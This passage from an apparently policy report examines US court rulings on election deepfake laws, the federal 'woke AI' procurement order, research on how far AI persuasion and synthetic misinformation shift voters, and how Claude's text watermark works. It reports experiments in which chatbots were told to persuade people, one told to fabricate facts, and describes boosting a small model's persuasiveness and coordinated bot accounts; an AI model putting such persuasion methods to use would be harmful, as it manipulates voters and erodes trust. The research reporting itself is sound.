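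| Minnesota nudification ban | Providers of the technology | xAI showed no urgent harm | In force, no final ruling |

According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content knowingly and with malice. It covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. Candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves, and satirists had to add a disclaimer. Anyone who received banned content could sue for damages.

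In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest. The evidence included the Biden robocalls and research suggesting that political deepfakes can affect voters' behaviour and trust. But he found that the law was not narrowly tailored to that interest. It covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, and it let people sue even if the speech had not harmed them. Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when and how to vote, or one that let only injured candidates sue.

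California's expert argued that deepfakes are memorable and spread too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Grok and to Community Notes, a system on X in which users add context to posts. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, largely because the state has the burden of proving that gentler methods would fail. The ruling therefore doesn't show that such methods work. If a forged recording of a candidate admitting to vote-buying appeared two days before an election, the candidate might have a strong defamation case, but a correction would have to reach voters within those two days.

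**AB 2655** required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove reported deepfakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result. Outside the main election period, platforms had to label such deepfakes as manipulated. The law exempted satire but didn't define it. Judge Mendez blocked it in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

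Mendez relied on Section 230 and did not rule on the constitutional question. Deciding whether to remove a post is what a publisher does, and Section 230 prevents states from treating platforms as publishers of their users' posts. He thought adding a label was similar to editing, so Section 230 barred the labelling duty too. This protection is less secure than the First Amendment's because Congress could amend Section 230.

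MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to revive the law. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. If California wins on Section 230, the First Amendment dispute will return.

Minnesota's election law makes it a crime to share realistic deepfakes of a candidate without consent, during set periods, to influence an election. The law has no exception for parody, and a candidate convicted under it can lose the right to hold office. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) describes the challenge by Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator.

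The district court refused to suspend the law in January 2025. It found that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient stake in the case) because the law did not cover videos he had labelled as parody. Franson had standing because she had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, but she had known about the law since voting for it in 2023. The appeals court agreed in February 2026 (Moreno, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*, 2026). X brought its own challenge, and a judge found in December 2025 that it lacked standing too (Goldman, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*). By August 2026, the court was holding the Kohls case for possible coordination with X's.

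The law has thus survived without any court deciding whether it is constitutional. An expert for the state argued that counterspeech could not deal with deepfakes, but cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded the expert's evidence.

Montana's law required disclosures on deepfake campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates that it had altered by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and a state official began an investigation.

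The committee sued, and on 16 September 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes that the law restricted speech by viewpoint as well as subject. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it applied to negative advertisements. The judge's injunction protected only the committee and its treasurer, so the state could still enforce the law against everyone else in the November election.

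### Why labels and bans fare differently

A mandatory label is easier to defend than a ban because it leaves the content available. But American law also protects people from having to say what the government wants, so the government must still justify requiring the label. How strong that justification must be depends on who has to speak and about what.

Political speakers get the most protection. California argued that its disclaimer for satire was like notices of who paid for a campaign advertisement, which courts review less strictly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed because satire is a creative work. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and Judge Mendez concluded that it "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a warning that took up 20% of an advertisement. India's draft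 rule, which would have required a label covering 10% of an image, might have met the same objection.

Some people saw the disclaimer as a fair compromise. On its *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) page, the Campaign Legal Center supports AB 2839, which it describes as banning deceptive impersonation of candidates while requiring only a disclaimer on satire. That defence would have been stronger if the law had required a smaller notice and had no rule favouring flattering fakes.

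Companies may get less protection when they describe their own products. A separate California law requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data. xAI sued, and the district court refused to suspend the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended that decision on appeal by citing the public's interest in transparency. Not all free-speech advocates oppose mandates. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports California, arguing that judges should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate facts about a commercial product, provided the burden isn't undue.

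If the Ninth Circuit accepts this reasoning, an American version of the EU's rules might survive only in part. Requiring a model's provider to add a machine-readable mark is somewhat like requiring product information, but requiring a visible label on a campaign's deepfake is closer to the disclaimer requirements that failed in California and Montana.

### "Woke AI" and the government as a buyer

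Critics of deepfake laws fear that officials will use truth as a reason to shape AI outputs. On 23 July 2025, US President Trump did this without mentioning deepfakes when he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December, gave agencies detailed guidance. According to GovCIO Media's summary of the principles, *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, a model must give accurate answers based on evidence and admit uncertainty. Its developer must not deliberately build in political judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

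MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Employees must also have a way to report models that don't meet the principles. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on within the department in May.

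The order calls for accurate answers, which few people would object to, but it also names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a source of inaccuracy, on the grounds that it leads to "the suppression or distortion of factual information". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had described DEI as the order's main target. Anyone who distrusted Newsom's judgment about a parody of Harris has the same reason to distrust an administration's judgment about which of its opponents' ideas distort the facts.

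Still, a condition on a purchase is usually much milder than a ban. A company can decline the contract and sell the same model to everyone else, and private users can still ask it whatever they like. Governments also have to specify what they buy. A public hospital could reasonably require its chatbot to follow the hospital's own medical guidelines. The December guidance is also milder than the order's title suggests. Axios found that it used the word "woke" only when citing that title and otherwise read like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. For national security systems, following the guidance is encouraged but not required.

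The difference shrinks if a company changes its main model to win the contract. The company could instead write special instructions for the government's version, which would leave other customers unaffected. But maintaining two versions costs money, and if the company retrains a single model for everybody, the government's preferences affect those other customers too.

Fear of losing a contract can have the same effect as fear of a fine. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, warns suppliers to study the new clauses to reduce the risk of termination. "Ideological" is vague, so a cautious developer might have its model avoid race and gender altogether, much as a platform deletes any video that looks doubtful. Enforcement may be too light to cause such caution. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance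 because it lets suppliers evaluate their own models and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

American constitutional law distinguishes between defining what public money buys and using that money to control speech elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It did so because the rule governed what the groups said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, the government can probably ask for a neutral model for its own staff, but it could not make an AI company's contract depend on how the company's public chatbot discusses gender.

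White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes a pending case about a harsher use of the government's position as a customer. A generative AI company sued after the government designated it a supply chain risk to national security. The company argues that the designation punishes it for its views.

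## How much harm does synthetic misinformation do?

Anyone who wants the state to control AI outputs because of deepfakes first has to show that synthetic misinformation does serious harm. The evidence is good for some of the harms that officials cite, but thin for the one that politicians mention most, the effect on votes. Officials tend to list swayed elections, emptied bank accounts and faked nude pictures together, as if evidence for one were evidence for all.

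### Four harms that need separate evidence

It helps to ask whether a harm would remain if everyone who saw the item knew it was fake.

Most of the changes in beliefs and votes caused by synthetic misinformation would disappear if people knew it was fake. A forged recording of a candidate admitting to vote-buying works because people think it is genuine, so this is a misinformation harm in the ordinary sense. However, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) that people who recognise an advertisement as synthetic may still feel worse about the politician in it.

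Synthetic media can also do harm without anyone believing a fake. When people trust genuine evidence less, a politician can more easily dismiss it as fabricated, an advantage called the liar's dividend. The false statement is then the politician's denial, which requires no AI.

Fraud also depends on deception, but it usually happens in private. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Rules on public misinformation would have done little to prevent this, because the criminals had no reason to label the call as AI-generated and there was no post for a platform to take down.

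Fake sexual images harm the people they depict even when everyone knows the images are fake, a point made in the case for fast removal in India. This harm, though serious, is therefore not mainly a result of misinformation. It is a much better reason for consent laws, such as Minnesota's ban on nudification, than for giving officials power over false statements. Damage to reputation is a mixed case. A fake video of a teacher shouting at a child hurts the teacher mostly if parents believe it, but some parents may remember the shouting and forget the correction.

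Fraud and fake intimate images are the easiest harms to establish, because a victim can point to the missing money or the picture. The totals are less certain, because a fraud report may not record whether the voice on the phone was cloned, and some people who fell for a clone would have fallen for a good human mimic. But few people on either side of the debate doubt that these harms are real and serious. The two sides disagree about the harm to votes and trust, which is spread thinly over millions of people and which nobody can see directly.

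### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were something like a test of the fear about votes, because campaigns used AI in their advertising on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracked these advertisements. In May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million at least. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 advertisements and just under $80 million in spending by 4 September. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reported that the group had counted 220 advertisements and $137 million in spending by 11 October.

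Political campaigns spent a final total of $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a report by the journalism institute Poynter (cited in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the advertisements. Spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies that the 2024 total was at most about $62,000.

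These sums are large, but Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so AI-made ads accounted for less than 2% of the total.

In the September count, 69% of the advertisements had no AI disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending. Undisclosed advertisements had bigger budgets on average, roughly $550,000 against $350,000 for disclosed ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, put the undisclosed share of AI campaign videos above 70% in October. The true share may well be higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds these advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers, and it misses some that carry none and look ordinary. It says its totals are an undercount for this reason.

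The count measures the use of AI, not deception, and includes footage that a campaign only enhanced with AI. Walker mentions cartoonish videos for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which worked more like internet jokes than like deepfakes. Others were lifelike, such as the attack ads Solender (2026) describes in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, which featured defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

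One advertisement from the Texas Senate race shows how hard it can be to separate true from false content in a synthetic video. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, made a realistic video that appeared to show the Democrat, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis at a desk. Talarico had made controversial remarks about God and gender, and the video combined several of them, altering some of the wording and removing some of the context. According to Dale Leal, a notice that AI had generated some of the content appeared only after 20 seconds. A viewer could come away with a roughly accurate idea of what Talarico had said and a false idea of how and when he said it. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reports that a conservative nonprofit group went further, with AI-made advertisements that skewed his words and positions.

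In cases like these, AI adds a face and a voice to a distortion that campaigns could always have made in print. This may make the distortion more memorable, but it could also backfire. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to present the real quotations without AI, because voters of both parties distrust it.

### Why the election results cannot settle the question

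After the vote, NPR reported that the AI-made advertisements had not swayed voters. That may well be correct, and it fits what political scientists know about advertising in general, but nobody can establish it from the election results alone.

Suppose a candidate attacked with AI-made advertisements loses by three points. Without them, the candidate might have lost by two points, by three, or by four if the advertisements provoked a backlash. A researcher can't measure the effect directly, because that would require observing the same race without the advertisements.

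Comparing races doesn't isolate the effect of AI advertisements, because campaigns didn't choose at random where to use them. They had reason to spend most in close races, which would differ from the rest even if the advertisements did nothing. Nine in ten of the advertisements came from one party's side, so anything that helped or hurt that party nationally would look like an effect of AI. Advertising spending overall followed a similar pattern. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that Senate advertising on the Republican side came to $267 million in the two weeks to 11 October, against $196 million for Democrats. In Texas, advertisers of all kinds spent more than $112 million on the Senate race in under three weeks of September, so trying to measure the effect of one video would be hopeless.

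If a campaign hadn't bought an AI-made attack ad, it would probably have bought one with actors, old footage or a sinister narrator. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the harm the two ads do, which could be close to zero even if political advertising works very well.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 cases that WIRED had collected from around the world during the 2024 elections. Many people had expected deepfakes to be widespread that year. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns had used AI to translate or polish their own material, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, for example by editing a picture or hiring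 an impersonator. The two concluded that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the tools for making it.

Their review is good evidence that 2024 was not the disaster some people had predicted. It is weaker evidence about effects, because 78 known cases are not a random sample and the most successful fakes might be ones nobody has identified. It is also two years old. The argument that a forger could have done the same without AI gets weaker as the price of AI tools falls, since a person who would never have hired an impersonator may well type a sentence into a free app.

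### Experiments on persuasion

An experiment supplies the missing comparison by assigning people at random. Two large projects, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, did this with chatbots.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to persuade each person of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across versions of the experiment, moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for.

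Talking with an AI model persuaded people more than reading a 200-word text by the same model. The text moved opinion by about 7 points, and the conversation moved it by about 3 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

Tailored manipulation, a popular fear, had little effect in these experiments. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Today's models are far more capable than those tested, so the figures may be too low for 2026, but the growth in computing power alone is not a sound basis for adjusting them.

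The most persuasive models were those that made the largest number of factual claims. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models more persuasive. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When they chose every setting for persuasion, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate.

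The evidence suggests that the models don't persuade people by lying. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all versions of the experiment, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both projects, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The inaccurate claims seem to appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

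If true claims persuade as well as false ones, a state rule that removed every falsehood from AI outputs would leave most of the persuasion in place. Reducing false beliefs would have some value, but officials who worry that chatbots will swing elections would still have that worry. They would have to argue for controls on persuasion itself, which is a much more ambitious aim than stopping deception.

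The other project dealt with candidates in real elections. In its American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the increase remained a month later. The effect was well below that on British policy issues, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. It reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs.

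Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day:

| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Gap in support between the two chatbots' groups | Change in one group, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
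| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 points | 7.2 points |

The larger figures compare people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the rival, so they combine two effects in opposite directions. The last column is a better guide to what one campaign's chatbot would achieve. In Poland, the gap was 9.5 points for one leading candidate and 6.3 for the other. All these figures are based on stated intentions, and the researchers had not planned the American analysis of vote choice in advance.

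In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts. Any rule on the accuracy of political chatbots would therefore restrict the right more than the left, and the right would probably call it censorship.

Neither project tested deepfakes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out about the election study. They were taking part in research, with no rival campaign competing for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call the research setting perhaps the most important limit on their findings, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI system outside a survey.

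### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

A 2-point effect in an experiment doesn't mean that a chatbot can add 2 points to a candidate's result. A rough estimate of the votes gained is

votes gained = number of voters × share of them reached × effect on each person reached.

Suppose a state has 4 million voters, a chatbot has an effect of 2 points, and a television advertisement has an effect of 0.5 points. The chatbot figure is close to the American result for Harris. The advertisement figure is an assumption, consistent with Vargiu and Nai's estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

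| Case | Share reached | Effect | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign chatbot that people have to seek out | 1% | 2 points | 800 |
| The same chatbot inside a popular app | 25% | 2 points | 20,000 |
| An AI-made television advertisement | 60% | 0.5 points | 12,000 |
| The part of that due to AI, if an ordinary advertisement has an effect of 0.4 points | 60% | 0.1 points | 2,400 |

The advertisement gains 15 times as many votes as the first chatbot, even though its effect on each person is a quarter as large. The two chatbots differ in how many people they reach, but the experiments measured only the effect on each person.

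Several things would shrink these numbers. If people talk to the chatbot a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasts, the 800 votes become about 270. People who seek out a party's chatbot probably already support it, so the party has fewer votes to gain from them. And if the rival has an equally good chatbot with the same reach, the two chatbots' effects roughly cancel out.

If the 2,400 votes due to AI moved from one candidate to the other, they could close a gap of up to 4,800 votes, because each switched vote changes the gap by two. That wouldn't change the result of most statewide races, but it could decide a very close one, and nobody would be able to prove afterwards that it had.

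The formula also leaves out fakes that do harm without changing anyone's opinions. A voter who obeyed the Biden robocalls and stayed at home would have lost a vote, so the small effects found in studies of persuasion don't show that false voting instructions do little harm.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

Some experts think the focus on persuasion misses the larger danger. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that he worries more about dishonest people dismissing something real as a deepfake than about fakes duping people.

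The liar's dividend is the advantage liars gain when the spread of fakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. Suppose viewers learn that 2 of every 100 videos of politicians taking bribes are fake. A politician who appears in such a video and claims it is a deepfake will convince hardly anyone. If the number rises to 40, the denial becomes quite plausible, and viewers would be right to take it more seriously. A genuine video then becomes much weaker evidence, even though no fake has deceived anyone.

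The best direct evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. When the scandal was reported in text, the false denial won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence, but it largely failed when participants saw a video of the scandal. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

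Both sides can use this result. The experiments found a liar's dividend, so the alarmed view has some evidence behind it. But the effect appeared for written reports, which politicians have called "fake news" for years without any help from AI, and was mostly absent for video, where deepfakes ought to matter most. The experiments took place before anyone with a phone could make a convincing video, so people may have trusted the video of a scandal because they still thought video was hard to fake. If so, repeating the study today might give a different result, and it would be one of the more useful experiments on this subject.

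Lower trust does harm when it leads people to doubt genuine content, but not when someone who used to believe every video starts checking where videos come from. A survey that only measures whether people trust what they see online doesn't show which is happening. Kreps adds that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise. That would help corrupt politicians and hurt people who film police violence and have no institution to confirm that their footage is real. Marks on content may help to confirm it, depending on how reliable they are.

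### The case for alarm

People who remain worried can accept nearly all of this evidence, because their argument is mostly about future harm and places nobody has studied.

Political strategists quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* call AI video persuasive as well as quick and cheap to make, and the growth in spending since 2024 suggests that campaigns agree. Persuasive chatbots are becoming cheap too. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and used a second model to choose the most persuasive of its possible replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Safeguards at OpenAI or Google don't apply to someone who runs such a model at home.

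Coordinated AI accounts could have the reach that the chatbots in the experiments lacked, because people who may not seek out a political chatbot do argue with strangers on social media. One operator could run thousands of accounts that join existing conversations, answer each person individually and agree with one another, making a fringe opinion look popular. The experiments did not test anything like this. Hidden bots might persuade more people than disclosed ones because people would not be on guard, or fewer because trading insults under a post is very different from a polite nine-minute conversation with a well-informed assistant.

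Some places have weaker defences against synthetic misinformation. In a presidential election in a rich democracy, hundreds of journalists will examine a suspicious recording within hours, but perhaps nobody will in a local election or in a country where the government has closed the independent newspapers. Results differed between the countries in Lin and colleagues' study, so American results shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The Massachusetts result suggests that people are easier to persuade on questions they haven't thought much about, and most elections in the world are about candidates and questions of that kind.

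This argument also gives a reason to doubt state control. A country without independent newspapers usually has a government that would misuse a power to remove falsehoods. Where synthetic misinformation could do the most harm, officials with that power could often do even more harm.

Finally, defenders of regulation argue that the lack of measured harm proves little because the harm is hard to measure. Most studies would indeed miss a small shift in votes or a slow loss of trust. But critics can say the same about the harms of control, since nobody counts the jokes that people decide not to post. Uncertainty may justify inexpensive precautions with modest side effects, but it is a poor basis for drastic ones. Anyone who claims that no study could ever detect the harm also cannot show that a control reduces it.

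### What would change minds

Sceptics ought to change their view if a field experiment found a clear effect of AI itself. A campaign could randomly assign towns to receive either an AI-made advertisement or a conventional one with the same message, then compare the votes. Such experiments are feasible because campaigns already test their mailings this way, although using a deceptive deepfake would be unethical. Sceptics should also reconsider if platform records showed that millions of voters had held long conversations with undisclosed partisan bots. The low figure for reach in the table above, which is the main reason for calm, would then be wrong.

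People alarmed about synthetic misinformation would have less reason to worry about votes if a well-designed field experiment found no detectable difference between AI-made and conventional advertisements, especially in a local race or a country with few independent media. The liar's dividend depends on whether false denials still fail against video now that nearly everyone knows how easy video is to fake. If they do after several more years of better deepfakes, the fear that nobody will believe genuine footage will look exaggerated.

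No study of elections would affect the case for protecting people from fraud or from sexual images made without their consent, because these harm their victims whether or not they influence an election.

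## Do labels and watermarks help, and what do they cost users?

Labels are the mildest of the output controls, but they are worth having only if they reduce harm. They can do so only if software or people can recognise AI output and the label then changes what readers believe or share. Recognition became a practical issue for many writers in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude would leave an invisible mark in its text.

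### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, so a random number normally decides between them.

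A watermark replaces the ordinary source of randomness with a formula that combines a secret key with the last few words. The formula produces numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knew pi and saw a list of the moves could work out that they came from pi.

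Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It is one of a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. SynthID-Text chooses each word through a kind of tournament. The software draws several candidates at their normal odds, so a likely word can enter more than once. Raschka explains in *Claude text watermarking* that a key and the recent words determine each candidate's score, and candidates with better scores are more likely to win.

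Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the software draws two candidates. If the key favours "overcast" at this point, the software picks it unless both draws are "grey", so "overcast" has a 75% chance of appearing. After a different phrase, the key is just as likely to favour "grey", so over many sentences each word appears about half the time, as it would without a watermark. But a detector with the key can work out which word was favoured each time. That word appears about 75% of the time in watermarked text, compared with 50% in text without a watermark. The real system works the same way but runs more rounds for each word.

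Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a watermark can only be hidden where the model already has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermarking key can't affect the next word. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker signal than essays or stories.

### Why short texts are hard to check

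A single matching word doesn't prove that a text is watermarked, because half the words in unmarked text would match by chance. In a sample paragraph from Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, a similar word could have replaced 8 of the 55 words. The illustrative table below assumes the same proportion in longer texts and a 75% match rate, as in the example above.

| Length of text | Free choices | Choices that match the key | Chance of at least that many matches in unmarked text |
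|---|---|---|---|
| 55 words | 8 | 6 | about 1 in 7 |
| 220 words | 32 | 24 | about 1 in 290 |
| 550 words | 80 | 60 | about 1 in 230,000 |

The match rate is the same in every row, but a longer text is much less likely to reach it by chance. A detector set to flag the 55-word paragraph would also wrongly flag one in seven unmarked paragraphs of that length. This is why the EU's Code of Practice exempts very short texts.

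A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved. The detector can't recognise text from another company's model, which would have a different key or a different kind of watermark. Someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a paragraph would have to check with every provider.

Claude attaches a signed note to the metadata of pictures it makes, following an open industry standard called C2PA that camera makers also use to record where a photograph came from. Software can verify the signature without a secret key, so the result doesn't depend on probability. OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks for images. Its *Supporting EU trustworthy AI ecosystem* says that metadata can hold more information, while a watermark helps preserve a signal as the picture moves around. Either kind of mark can be lost in ordinary use or removed on purpose, so a missing mark doesn't show that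 a person made the content.

### The dispute over Claude

The EU's marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days later, Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) reported that Anthropic would mark Claude's output worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all models launched on or after 2 August mark their text, whether people use them through Anthropic's own apps, its programming tool Claude Code, or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also added watermarks to several older models, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

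Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". Mike Masnick doubts this in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), because websites routinely adjust what they offer by country. OpenAI later decided to mark text and code generated in the EU, according to Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026), which supports Masnick's view. But the AI Act can also apply to output generated elsewhere and used in the EU, so marking everything is legally safer.

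Many people objected that a watermark could appear on their own writing. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover grammar correction or translation, but Stan (2026) points out in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that a watermark built into the model can't distinguish text the model drafted from text it only corrected. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, replies that the law neither requires nor forbids a mark on edited text. Edwards (2026) adds in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* that marks would be nearly useless if only wholly AI-written text could carry them.

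Translation is a stronger example of the problem than the proofread email. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated report can carry as strong a watermark as one that Claude invented. If Claude corrects only the grammar in an email, almost all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections are probably too few for a detector to find the watermark.

The reaction to Anthropic's text watermarks was angry. One user quoted in TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* predicted that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". Edwards describes complaints from small businesses and from fiction writers, who feared a misleading mark could ruin their reputations. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press offices that a release they had drafted themselves could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to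 tidy it. Edwards finds it strange that Google had already done something very similar with much less protest.

Some writers also feared that watermarks would make the text worse. 404 Media's *Anthropic's text watermarking proves AI companies do not care at all* objects to the idea that "overcast" and "grey" are interchangeable. They aren't to a careful writer, but a model without a watermark would also have chosen between them at random. The objection therefore applies to letting a model choose one's words, with or without a watermark, and a writer can still change them.

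Anthropic reports that in its own tests, watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites two tests from the SynthID-Text paper. In one, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini model and found no significant difference in the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the other, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. The Gemini results are good evidence that ordinary readers won't notice a difference, though they don't rule out an occasional worse sentence. Anthropic gives no figures for Claude. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports research suggesting that watermarks can also change how a model behaves and make it less secure.

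Anthropic's answer is stronger on privacy. Claude's watermark can reveal that someone used Claude but not who, because neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation. Chinese rules, by contrast, allow the authorities to connect a file to a verified account.

### When a correct result leads to a false accusation

Masnick's main worry is how people will use watermarks. Many people are hostile to any use of AI, and he expects them to accuse writers who use it reasonably. He writes in Techdirt that he uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he points to a five-point scale for describing such differences. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI at all.

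In a hypothetical case, a university checks 20,000 essays with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked essays and catches 95% of marked ones.

| How the student worked | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 17,000 | 170 |
| Wrote a draft in another language and had Claude translate it | 1,000 | 950 |
| Had Claude write the essay | 2,000 | 1,900 |

An error rate of 1% would put 170 students who had never used Claude under suspicion. The university could avoid nearly all of these mistakes by requiring stronger evidence. With a limit of 1 in 230,000, as in the longest text above, it would probably flag none of the 17,000.

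The stricter limit would not help students who had Claude translate their own drafts. The detector correctly flags their essays, because Claude chose the words, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that they didn't do the work. At the original 1% error rate, 1,120 of the 3,020 flagged essays (37%) would come from students who had worked without AI or written their own drafts.

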